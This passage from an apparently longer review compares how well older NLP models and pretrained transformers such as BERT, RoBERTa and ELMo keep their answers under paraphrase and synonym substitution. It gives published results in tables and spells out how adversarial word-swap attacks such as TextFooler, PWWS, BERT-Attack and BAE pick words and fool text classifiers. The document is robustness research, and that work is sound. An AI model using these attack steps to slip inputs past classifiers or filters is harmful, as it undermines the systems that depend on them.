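RoBERTa changed 5.5% of the answers it had originally got right and 20.88% of those it had got wrong. The same split for the other models follows from their accuracies and flip rates:

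| Model | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 82 of 608 (13.5%) | 90 of 518 (17.4%) |
| BiLSTM | 96 of 581 (16.5%) | 92 of 545 (16.9%) |
| BERT | 51 of 812 (6.3%) | 56 of 314 (17.8%) |
| RoBERTa | 52 of 944 (5.5%) | 38 of 182 (20.9%) |
| GPT-3 | 67 of 911 (7.4%) | 47 of 215 (21.9%) |

The pretrained models were more stable than the bag-of-words model only when their answers were right. One plausible reason is that a model's wrong answers tend to score only slightly above the alternatives, so a small change in wording can change the answer.

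This also means that a more accurate model will usually have a lower flip rate, because more of its answers are right. For example, if RoBERTa had been only as accurate as BERT, but had changed its right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, its flip rate would have been 9.8%, slightly higher than BERT's. RoBERTa's better score on PaRTE therefore reflects its greater accuracy on entailment, with no sign of a further gain in stability.

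### Whether the older models could do the task

The bag of words and the BiLSTM got 54% and 52% of the original pairs right, when random guessing would get about half. Verma and colleagues warn that the older models' high flip rates may be connected with this. Near-chance accuracy could raise or lower the flip rate, since a model that always answered "not entailed" would never change its answer, while one that guessed at random on every pair would change it half the time. The BiLSTM's flip rate of 16.7% is well below half, so it was responding fairly consistently to something in the text, but something almost unrelated to entailment. Its flip rate measures how stable this irrelevant pattern was under paraphrase. In the table, the BiLSTM changed its right answers about as often as its wrong ones, as one would expect if it was mostly right by luck.

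The models' scores on MNLI also suggest that the BiLSTM had learned very little. BERT scored 90.0% and RoBERTa 92.7%. Both scores are higher than those in the RoBERTa paper for models of the same size, so they probably count only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed". MNLI's three original labels are about equally common, so a model that always answered "not entailed" would then score about 65%, close to the BiLSTM's 66.7%.

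LSTMs can do better than this. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, reported 70.2% on three-label MNLI for a plain BiLSTM and 74.2% for a stacked one. PaRTE is therefore good evidence that BERT and RoBERTa seldom change a correct answer when someone lightly rewords the text, but much weaker evidence that an LSTM would do so more often, because it included no LSTM that had learned the task.

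### Paraphrased questions

Question answering allows a fairer comparison, because LSTM-based systems did it reasonably well. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, reworded questions from SQuAD and compared BERT with two such systems, DrQA and BiDAF. They trained a network to rewrite a question using a suggested word or phrase from a large database of paraphrases. They kept a new question only if two crowd workers agreed that it meant the same as the original, which left 1,062 questions. They didn't use any question-answering model to write or choose the questions.

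The rewording was slight. In one example, "What was happening to subscriber numbers" became "What was going on with subscriber numbers", and the model's answer changed from "flattened" to "growth". On average, F1 fell from 90.8 to 87.6 for BERT, from 76.9 to 73.5 for BiDAF and from 76.3 to 74.3 for DrQA. BERT lost about as much as BiDAF and more than DrQA. It still answered many more of the reworded questions correctly, but it had also been about 14 points ahead on the original questions. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding that pretrained models' advantage in question answering is no larger than their accuracy on familiar questions would predict.

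BERT did better than DrQA and BiDAF on a second set of 56 questions, which Gan and Ng wrote by hand to be misleading. They looked for passages containing a wrong answer of the right type, such as another year, and reworded the question with words found near that wrong answer. For example, one passage mentions that *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for HDTV from 2009. When the question used "televised" instead of "shown", the predicted year changed from 2009 to 1963. Rewording reduced the number of exactly correct answers from 46 to 32 for BERT, from 40 to 22 for DrQA and from 42 to 17 for BiDAF.

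The set is small, but the differences are large and suggest when pretraining helps. A system can answer many SQuAD questions by finding the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question. An ordinary paraphrase reduces this overlap a little, but these questions shared the most words with the wrong part of the passage. They misled BERT too, but less often than the LSTM-based systems.

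The ranking of pretrained models can also depend on which questions a researcher paraphrases. *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (2026) reports that RoBERTa did better than ALBERT on paraphrased questions from SQuAD, but ALBERT did best on paraphrased questions from QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions.

### Paraphrased requests to a dialogue system

*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) tested models that turn a user's request into a structured record, such as one showing that the user wants a train to Cambridge that arrives by 20:45. To paraphrase a request, the researchers gave its record to a text generator, which wrote a new sentence. They then filtered out sentences with missing or extra information. Paraphrasing changed about 74% of the words, and human annotators judged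 97% of a sample acceptable.

BERT and an LSTM called MILU labelled the parts of a request, while CopyNet and GPT-2 wrote out the record as text. Of the four models, only BERT and GPT-2 were pretrained. The table gives F1 scores on two collections of conversations, before and after paraphrasing.

| Model | Pretrained | MultiWOZ | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | No | 91.3 → 87.2 | 74.2 → 69.6 |
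| BERT | Yes | 93.4 → 88.5 | 78.8 → 74.6 |
| CopyNet | No | 91.0 → 87.4 | 67.8 → 61.4 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 91.5 → 88.2 | 78.8 → 72.9 |

Pretraining made almost no difference to how many points a model lost when its input was paraphrased. BERT lost 0.8 points more than MILU on MultiWOZ and 0.3 less on Frames, and GPT-2 lost at most half a point less than CopyNet. The pretrained models scored higher on the paraphrased input only because they already scored higher on the original.

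The paper concludes that pretrained models are relatively more robust, but this describes an average over four kinds of change, two of which imitate speech. On MultiWOZ, simulated speech-recognition errors lowered MILU's score by 13.4 points and BERT's by 11.1, a larger gap between the models than for any other kind of change. The researchers also asked people to phrase 120 requests aloud in two ways each and transcribed them with a speech-recognition program. On these 240 requests MILU scored 63.6 and BERT 65.2, both about 28 points below their original scores, so BERT's small lead was about the same as on the original test. The researchers attributed 21 of BERT's 48 errors at least partly to the variety of people's wording.

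### Synonyms

In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) compared an LSTM with DistilBERT, a version of BERT with half as many layers, on Amazon electronics reviews. They first attacked a convolutional network and collected the word changes that made it misclassify text, such as replacing "good" with "fantastic" before a noun. They then made these changes in the test reviews without using output from the LSTM or DistilBERT.

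| Words changed | LSTM accuracy | DistilBERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 88.4% |

After one change, the LSTM had lost three points and DistilBERT one. After three changes, DistilBERT had lost 4.6 points and the LSTM 4.2. The test set contained over 36,000 reviews, so these differences are probably not due to chance. Singh and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's early stability to attention, which lets the model use context to make up for one odd word. This protection weakens as more of the surrounding words change. The explanation is reasonable, but DistilBERT was also pretrained and the LSTM was not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining.

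The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the LSTM, because changes that cause errors in one network without pretraining may cause more errors in another such network than in DistilBERT. Some of the changes were also not synonyms. For example, one rule replaced "first" with "second".

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, ran a more careful test and a closer comparison with and without pretraining. Text-to-SQL models translate a question into a query that a database can run. In Spider, the usual dataset, most questions use the exact names of the database's tables and columns, which real users often don't know. Four graduate students replaced these names with common synonyms, such as "nation" for "country", and native English speakers reviewed the results. A replacement only had to keep the correct query the same, so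 "dog" could become "puppy" if the database had an entry for dogs but none for puppies.

| Model | Original questions | With synonyms | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% | 49% |
| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% | 53% |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% | 54% |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% | 69% |

The last two rows show the same system with and without BERT as its input layer, which is a better comparison than a whole LSTM against a whole transformer. BERT added 7.0 points on the original questions and 14.6 on those with synonyms, so about half of its benefit on the reworded questions is additional robustness. Adding BERT also makes the system larger, so size could account for some of the gain.

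All four systems lost more than 20 points, a far larger drop than in the tests of ordinary paraphrase. The systems relied heavily on matching words in the question to names in the database, and the students had replaced those words. For RAT-SQL with BERT, the F1 score for choosing which columns to return fell from 0.91 to 0.70, while the score for combining conditions with "and" or "or" hardly changed. When Gan and colleagues gave the system a list of synonyms for each name, its accuracy on the reworded questions rose from 48.2% to 62.6% without any retraining. Most of the failure therefore came from not connecting words with their synonyms. BERT helped with this but was far from solving it.

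### ELMo, an LSTM with pretraining

Most of these studies compare LSTMs without pretraining to transformers with it. ELMo, a model from 2018, separates pretraining from architecture because it is a pair of LSTMs pretrained on unlabelled text, one reading forwards and the other backwards. Unlike GloVe, it gives a word a vector that depends on the sentence. It has about 94 million weights, just over a quarter as many as BERT Large.

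Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested ELMo alongside BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained transformer. In one test, they replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. The table gives scores before and after one word was replaced. The scores are percentages correct, F1 scores or correlations, depending on the task.

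| Task | ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 84.8 → 75.1 | 90.4 → 65.7 | 93.1 → 73.2 |
| Sentiment | 87.6 → 73.1 | 92.2 → 67.5 | 94.0 → 74.2 |
| Finding names in text | 90.2 → 69.3 | 92.6 → 74.1 | 93.3 → 74.5 |
| Semantic similarity | 80.7 → 67.4 | 82.5 → 69.4 | 83.9 → 70.0 |
| Question answering | 85.5 → 75.0 | 91.6 → 71.5 | 94.9 → 78.1 |

ELMo lost less than BERT on three of the five tasks, and it also scored higher than BERT on those three after the change. On sentiment, ELMo lost 14.5 points and BERT lost 24.7. The two lost about the same amount on semantic similarity, and ELMo lost slightly more on finding names. A pretrained LSTM therefore doesn't necessarily handle synonyms worse than a pretrained transformer. Moradi and Samwald didn't test an LSTM without pretraining, so their results can't show how much pretraining helped ELMo.

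The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain. The researchers found that many automatic changes altered the meaning, so they checked the synonym examples by hand until they had 200 for each task. With so few examples, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about six points. The original scores come from the full test sets, and the 200 chosen examples may have been harder than average even before the change. Some replacements were also strange, such as "valued rock" for "precious stone".

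### Typos, added text and opposites

Several studies from the same period tested other changes to the text and also called the result robustness, but their findings can differ from those for synonyms and paraphrases. Moradi and Samwald tested typing errors in single words, such as inserted, dropped or swapped letters, and ELMo lost the fewest points on all five tasks. In question classification, it lost an average of 8.8 points, compared with 15.8 for BERT. ELMo builds its representation of a word from the letters, so a misspelt word still resembles the correct one. This result reflects how a model reads its input and is little evidence of whether it can recognise synonyms.

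For entailment, Aspillaga and colleagues mostly added irrelevant text or misspelt a word. They did not test synonyms or paraphrases, although their conclusion that transformers are "more robust than recurrent neural network models" could easily be read as covering both. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on five altered sets.

| Test | BiLSTM | Stacked BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
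| Original | 70.2% | 74.2% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 57.0% | 47.2% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 51.4% | 39.5% | 57.3% | 59.0% |
| "and true is true" five times after the premise | 49.7% | 48.2% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| One misspelt word | 65.0% | 51.1% | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| Opposites | 13.2% | 15.1% | 64.6% | 63.9% |

BERT and RoBERTa had the highest accuracy in every row, but their accuracy didn't always fall the least. Even for irrelevant text, the comparison depends on where the text is added. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by 24.8 points for BERT and only 13.2 for the plain BiLSTM, while adding it five times to the premise lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for BERT and 20.5 for the BiLSTM.

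The last row is the most relevant to paraphrase. In these examples, the hypothesis repeats the premise but replaces one word with its opposite, such as "failure" with "success", so the correct answer is always "contradiction". A model that ignored individual words would give the same answer after a synonym swap, but it would fail this test. BERT and RoBERTa got nearly two-thirds of the examples right, so their stability under paraphrase doesn't come only from ignoring individual words. This result also partly settles the doubt about whether filling in blanks would teach BERT to tell opposites apart. The BiLSTMs did much worse than the one in three expected from guessing, probably because they took two nearly identical sentences as a sign of entailment.

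La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, tested a related ability, classifying sentences that contain negation or mixed opinions. They trained small LSTMs with about 40,000 weights and fine-tuned BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, and both kinds of model scored 90% to 91% on the ordinary test set. The researchers then filled in templates such as "This [type of film] movie is not [very] [bad]", where the correct label is favourable. BERT got 79% of these negated sentences right and the LSTMs 48%. On sentences that mixed praise with criticism, BERT scored 70% and the LSTMs 51%.

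A much deeper LSTM, also without pretraining and 90% accurate on SST-2, got only 58% of the negated sentences right. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that pretraining matters more here than depth or attention, but say they can't conclude anything definite. These templates test whether a model understands a construction, not whether it gives the same answer to a sentence and its paraphrase. But they show that models that score 90% on SST-2 can differ greatly in how they handle unfamiliar wording.

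### Paraphrase in later models

Later language models usually answer questions directly, without fine-tuning on a particular task. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measured how consistently ten of them answered multiple-choice questions in three wordings: the original and one paraphrase each by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Choi presented each wording with the answer choices in eight different orders and recorded the share of correct answers. The consistency score is based on how much this share varies between the three wordings:

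consistency = −log₂(average standard deviation across the wordings)

A higher score means less variation. Reversing the logarithm makes the results easier to read:

| Model | Average standard deviation, general knowledge | Average standard deviation, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.263 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.096 | 0.047 |
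| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.099 | 0.055 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.093 | 0.028 |

These figures can be roughly converted to flip rates by assuming that the order of the choices made no difference, so that a model was either always right or always wrong on a given wording. If one wording disagreed with the other two, the standard deviation for that question would be 0.47 or 0.58, depending on whether Choi used the population or sample formula. Claude's average of 0.093 would then mean that one wording disagreed on 16% to 20% of the general-knowledge questions. The rate for a single paraphrase compared with its original, as in PaRTE, would be two-thirds of that, or about 11% to 13%. In mathematics it would be 3% to 4%.

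These numbers do not show that paraphrase robustness had got worse since RoBERTa's 8%, because Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B was always right for one or two of the wordings but not for all three. These made up about a quarter of the available general-knowledge questions and nearly two-fifths of the mathematical ones, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. The selection also makes the 8B model look more inconsistent than it is, which exaggerates the benefit of size within the Llama family. A language model wrote each paraphrase, and Choi reports no human check that every one kept its meaning. The measure also does not count cases where a model changes from one wrong answer to another.

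The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The larger models answered about 85% to 88% of the general-knowledge questions correctly but varied noticeably between wordings. In mathematics, the most accurate model was also the most consistent. Choi made the smallest Llama model more consistent by training it to restate each question and check its answer against a paraphrase. Its average standard deviation on general knowledge fell from 0.220 to 0.162, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

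## Synonym attacks on LSTM models and BERT

A synonym attack tailors its inputs to each model, unlike the fixed rewordings, which were the same for every model. Jin and colleagues made the main comparison using an attack called TextFooler. On every dataset, BERT got fewer than 20% of the texts right after the attack. It still did better than an LSTM at classification, but on the entailment dataset SNLI it did no better than models without a pretrained network.

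### How TextFooler works

TextFooler can send texts to a model and get back the probability the model assigns to each label, but it has no access to the model's weights, design or training data. It attacks only texts that the model classifies correctly.

The program begins by ranking the words. It deletes each one in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. Write F_Y(X) for the probability that the model gives label Y on text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the model still predicts the correct label Y after the deletion, the importance of w is

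I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Z, the program adds the rise in Z's probability:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

For example, a word scores 0.3 if deleting it lowers the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. A word scores 1.0 if deleting it lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.4 and so raises the only other label's probability from 0.1 to 0.6. The program then excludes function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

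Starting with the most important word, it then does the following:

1. It lists up to 50 of the nearest words in a table of word vectors, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.7. The vectors are of the corrected kind that Alzantot and colleagues used, tuned so that close neighbours are mostly synonyms.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and measures how similar the result is to the original, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates that fall below a set threshold.
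4. It sends the surviving versions to the model. If any of them changes the predicted label, it picks the one most similar to the original and stops.
5. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the probability of the correct label the most, and moves on to the next word.

If the program runs out of words to swap before the label changes, the attack fails on that text. The program never undoes a swap to try a different combination, so a combination that would change the label may still exist. The after-attack accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect search with the same rules.

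One published example is an unfavourable film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived" to "engineered", "situations" to "circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an LSTM then labelled the review favourable. Ranking the words alone took 12 queries, one for each word. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so the LSTM must still have labelled the review correctly after the first two swaps. "Impossibly" and "estranged" stayed unchanged, either because they ranked lower or because no candidate replacement both passed the filters and lowered the probability. The new sentence is still plainly unfavourable, though "engineered" is a milder criticism than "contrived".

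### Accuracy before and after the attack

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The classification datasets were MR (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB, Yelp, AG News (news items in four topics) and a collection of real and fake news articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the attack for BERT Base and for the LSTM, which used GloVe vectors.

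| Dataset | Average length in words | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
| IMDB | 215 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Yelp | 152 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| AG News | 43 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
| Fake news | 885 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 |

BERT kept more of its accuracy on all five. The difference is largest on IMDB, where the two models started about a point apart. The attack success rates there are

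LSTM: 1 − 0.3/89.8 = 99.7%

BERT: 1 − 13.6/90.9 = 85.0%

The attack failed on about one in seven of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and on about one in 300 of those that the LSTM had classified correctly. It used an average of 1,134 queries per review against BERT, compared with 666 against the LSTM, and changed 6.1% of the words, compared with 5.1%. The attack also needed more queries and more changed words against BERT on the other four datasets.

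The difference was only 2.9 points on the fake news dataset. Both models kept more accuracy there than on the other datasets, probably because of the task. Jin and colleagues found that their program could easily make a real article look fake to a model but had much more trouble making a fake article look real.

The entailment experiments compared BERT with ESIM and with InferSent, an older network that encodes each sentence separately. MNLI has a matched test set, with the same genres as the training data, and a mismatched one, with different genres.

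| Dataset | InferSent | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.3 → 3.5 | 86.5 → 5.1 | 89.4 → 4.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 70.9 → 6.7 | 77.6 → 7.7 | 85.1 → 9.6 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 69.6 → 6.9 | 75.8 → 7.3 | 82.1 → 8.3 |

BERT was about as easy to fool as the two older models. On SNLI, its score under attack fell between theirs, and with 1,000 examples none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. On MNLI, the attack cut its lead over ESIM from more than six points to one or two. Scores this close to zero may be too low to separate the models, but the attack on SNLI also took about the same effort against each one, needing 57 to 60 queries and replacing 18.0% to 18.5% of the words.

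Part of the reason may be that the attack changed the hypothesis, which averages only eight words on SNLI, so one or two swaps were usually enough. In one example, BERT changed its answer when "The child is at the beach" became "The youngster is at the shore". Swaps in a short hypothesis can also change the correct answer, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. If "a kid" becomes "a girl", a premise that mentions only a kid no longer entails the hypothesis. Some of the changed answers may therefore have been right.

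Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, also ran TextFooler on the premises, which are about twice as long as the hypotheses. BERT's accuracy under attack was 20.8% on SNLI and 25.3% on matched MNLI, even though the attack changed a third of the words in SNLI and a quarter in MNLI. These results cover only BERT, so they don't show whether its advantage over ESIM would return when the attack is on the premise.

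### Choosing the words at random

To see how much of the damage came from targeting important words, Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead. They kept the share of words changed and the method of choosing replacements the same.

| BERT's accuracy | MR | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Synonyms for random words | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
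| TextFooler | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

When the program picked words at random, its success rate fell from 87% to 21% on MR, from 87% to 14% on AG News, and from 96% to 34% on SNLI. The SNLI rate is still high for a swap of one or two words. Ordinary rewording would probably produce lower rates, because the program still looked for the most damaging synonym for each word.

This control didn't include an LSTM, so it can't show whether BERT's advantage is larger or smaller when the words are random. The closest LSTM figure is from Ren, Deng and colleagues' *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019). They replaced random words in IMDB reviews with random synonyms, which lowered a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy from 84.9% to 37.8%. But their program kept replacing words until the predicted label changed, and it replaced 18% of the words,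 or nearly 60 in a review of average length, so BERT might have done badly too.

### Worst cases and shared inputs

Jin and colleagues also gave each model the altered texts that had fooled the others. The table shows the IMDB results for the LSTM, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), which they had also attacked.

| Altered texts that fooled | CNN's accuracy | LSTM's accuracy | BERT's accuracy |
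|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| LSTM | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |

BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the texts that fooled the LSTM. This doesn't by itself show that BERT is more robust, because the LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of the texts that fooled BERT. Both models did well on texts that the attack program had tuned to the other model's weaknesses.

The first row is a better comparison because the LSTM and BERT received the same texts, and the program had queried neither model to produce them. BERT was 5.3 points ahead, compared with 13.3 points when the program attacked each model separately. On SNLI, ESIM scored 62.7% and BERT 67.7% on texts that had fooled InferSent. BERT had no lead on SNLI when the models were attacked directly, though it was already 2.9 points ahead of ESIM on the original pairs.

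These results differ because the two methods measure different things. A test on shared inputs measures how often a model is right on one of the rewordings that the attack's rules permit for each text, while an attack on each model separately estimates how often a model is right on *all* of them.

A small difference on the first measure can become a large one on the second. Suppose every text has 200 permitted rewordings, and a model gets each one wrong with a probability of 1%, independently of the rest. The model is right on 99% of rewordings, but it is right on all 200 for only

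0.99²⁰⁰ = 13% of texts

If the error rate is 0.5% instead, the share rises to 37%. Two models whose error rates on the same inputs differ by half a point would therefore be 24 points apart after a perfect attack. With 2,000 rewordings for each text, both would fall to almost zero, and the attack would no longer reveal a clear difference between them. Real errors aren't independent, since a model that mishandles one synonym often mishandles similar ones, so the true figures would fall less steeply.

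The right measure depends on the use. The worst case matters for a spam filter, because senders can test many versions of a message. Shared inputs are closer to what a system that sorts customer reviews will face, since customers aren't searching for wording that fools it.

Testing models on the same texts can also favour one kind of model if the texts came from an attack on another kind, as may have happened in the DistilBERT test on Amazon reviews. Li and colleagues found that on IMDB texts that had fooled BERT Large, BERT Base got 71% right and an LSTM got 75%. In the same comparison on MNLI, BERT Base got 45% and ESIM got 60%. The ranking is reversed in Jin and colleagues' first row, where the texts came from an attack on a CNN that used the same GloVe vectors as the LSTM.

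The tables in Jin and colleagues' paper mostly don't support their claim that texts that fool BERT transfer better to other models than texts that fool less accurate models. Texts that fooled the LSTM lowered the CNN's accuracy more than texts that fooled BERT did, and texts that fooled ESIM lowered InferSent's accuracy more. Only ESIM did clearly worse on the texts that fooled BERT.

### Other sources of replacement words

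TextFooler takes its candidate replacement words from a fixed table of word vectors. Three other attacks from 2019 and 2020 use different sources, and BERT's advantage over the LSTM varies with the source.

Ren and colleagues' attack, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another, choosing the one that appears most often in texts with other labels. It decides which word to replace first by combining how much the correct label's probability drops when the word is hidden with how much it drops when the word is replaced by its best synonym. In one IMDB review, changing only "funny" to "laughable" turned the prediction from positive to negative. PWWS lowered the LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 84.9% to 2.0%. It lowered the accuracy of another LSTM, which sorted Yahoo! Answers questions by topic, from 92.0%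 to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues tested only LSTMs and convolutional networks.

One of their comparisons suggests that ranking the words matters less than Jin and colleagues' control implies. When the program took the words of an IMDB review in order and chose the most damaging synonym for each, the LSTM's accuracy fell to 3.6%, nearly as low as with the full attack. The program changed 4.3% of the words, slightly more than the full attack's 3.4%.

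BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, uses BERT itself to generate candidate replacements. It feeds a pretrained BERT the sentence with no words hidden and takes the 48 or so words that BERT ranks as most likely at the position being attacked. Leaving the original word visible helps keep the candidates close to it in meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might rank "dog" just as highly. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack also removes antonyms from the candidates.

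| BERT-Attack | LSTM | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.8 → 10.2 | 90.9 → 11.4 | 98.2 → 12.4 |
| Yelp | 96.0 → 1.1 | 95.6 → 5.1 | 97.9 → 8.2 |

BERT Base's lead over the LSTM on IMDB was 13 points under TextFooler but is only about one point under this attack. The difference comes mainly from the LSTM, which kept 10.2% of its accuracy under this attack and only 0.3% under TextFooler. The attack changed more words to fool BERT Base (4.4%) than to fool the LSTM (2.7%), so BERT still had some advantage. BERT Large has three times as many weights as BERT Base but kept only one to three points more accuracy.

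Li and colleagues ran their own control for the ranking on MNLI hypotheses. BERT's accuracy fell to 7.9% when the program started with the most important words, 20.2% when the order was random and 27.2% when it started with the least important. Accuracy fell much further than in Jin and colleagues' random test because the program could change more words. It changed 12.2% of words in random order, compared with 8.8% with the ranking. The ranking therefore mainly reduces how many words must be changed, and an attacker willing to change a few more can do without it.

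*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also uses BERT to find candidate replacements, but hides the original word first. BERT could suggest "bad" for a hidden "good" in "the food was good", so BAE filters candidates by sentence similarity and part of speech and, in sentiment tasks, removes opposites. Other versions of BAE also insert new words. The table covers only the version that replaces words, along with Garg and Ramakrishnan's own run of TextFooler. MPQA contains short phrases that express opinions, Subj contains sentences to sort into subjective and objective, and TREC contains questions to sort by type.

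| Dataset | LSTM, original | LSTM, TextFooler | LSTM, BAE | BERT, original | BERT, TextFooler | BERT, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 81.2% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% |
| MPQA | 89.4% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 90.7% | 36.2% | 43.9% |
| Subj | 91.9% | 58.5% | 50.2% | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% |
| TREC | 90.2% | 42.4% | 32.4% | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% |

Under BAE, BERT was far more accurate than the LSTM on MR and Subj, and the two models were close on the other datasets. Under TextFooler, BERT was again more accurate on MR and Subj, but it finished 12 points below the LSTM on MPQA and lost its entire original lead on TREC. Garg and Ramakrishnan also tested single-sentence reviews from Amazon, Yelp and IMDB. TextFooler left BERT about level with the LSTM on Amazon and Yelp and 12 points ahead on IMDB, but each set had only 100 test sentences.

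A difference between the LSTMs may explain why these results seem to contradict Jin and colleagues' finding that BERT was clearly more robust. Garg and Ramakrishnan gave their LSTM the synonym-tuned word vectors, the kind TextFooler uses to find candidates. TextFooler's replacements therefore had vectors close to those of the original words, and the LSTM's input hardly changed. The table fits this explanation, since the LSTM did better under TextFooler than under BAE on all four datasets, while BERT did worse on three of them. The choice of word vectors, which requires almost no extra compute, may have protected the LSTM against TextFooler about as well as pretraining protected BERT.

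The vectors can't explain everything, because BERT also did much better than in Jin and colleagues' test, keeping 30.7% on MR instead of 11.5%. The attack itself must have been weaker, probably because of stricter filters. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, show how much the filters matter. They ran all four attacks on the same fine-tuned BERT models:

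| Attack | Candidates | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonym-tuned vectors | 85% | 90% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 65% | 92% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 79% | 93% |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | 14% | 32% |

BAE and BERT-Attack use similar candidates but have very different success rates. The version of BAE in this test required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, whereas BERT-Attack required only 0.2. Garg and Ramakrishnan's paper gives a threshold of 0.8 for BAE, so two tests of "BAE" may not be equally strong. After-attack accuracies from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the difference between two models under the same attack is more reliable than either figure alone. Hauser and colleagues mainly argue that most of the successful swaps don't preserve the meaning. If so, all of these success rates overstate how vulnerable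 the models are to paraphrase.

### An LSTM that did better than BERT

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, report the strongest result in an LSTM's favour. Before the attack, their LSTM, which had an attention layer on top, predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews about as accurately as BERT (70.5% compared with 70.6%). The attack used the models' weights to calculate which replacements would do the most harm.

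When the attack replaced words with WordNet synonyms, it fooled BERT on 84.6% of the Yelp reviews and the LSTM on 47.9%. On SNLI, the rates were 53.8% for BERT and 40.7% for the LSTM. Typing errors fooled the LSTM more often than BERT, with rates of 67.2% and 42.4% on Yelp. When the attack could use synonyms, typing errors and words suggested by BERT, it succeeded on 97.6% of the reviews for BERT and 88.1% for the LSTM. It had to change 19.2% of the words to fool the LSTM, compared with 4.3% for BERT.

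The LSTM's low rates may partly reflect a weak search for harmful swaps. HotFlip, an older attack that also uses the model's weights and can swap in any word from the vocabulary, succeeded against the LSTM on 16.3% of the Yelp reviews. Swaps limited to WordNet synonyms succeeded on 47.9%, so HotFlip must have missed many harmful swaps. The newer attack may have missed some too. An attack that uses only the model's output probabilities, like TextFooler, might give a different ranking.

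Wang and colleagues conclude that attention makes LSTMs much more robust. In this comparison, they relied on Jin and colleagues' finding that a plain LSTM is less robust than BERT and didn't attack one themselves, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume every LSTM is easier to fool than BERT. ESIM, which also has attention, was likewise about as hard to fool as BERT on SNLI.

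### Larger and newer models

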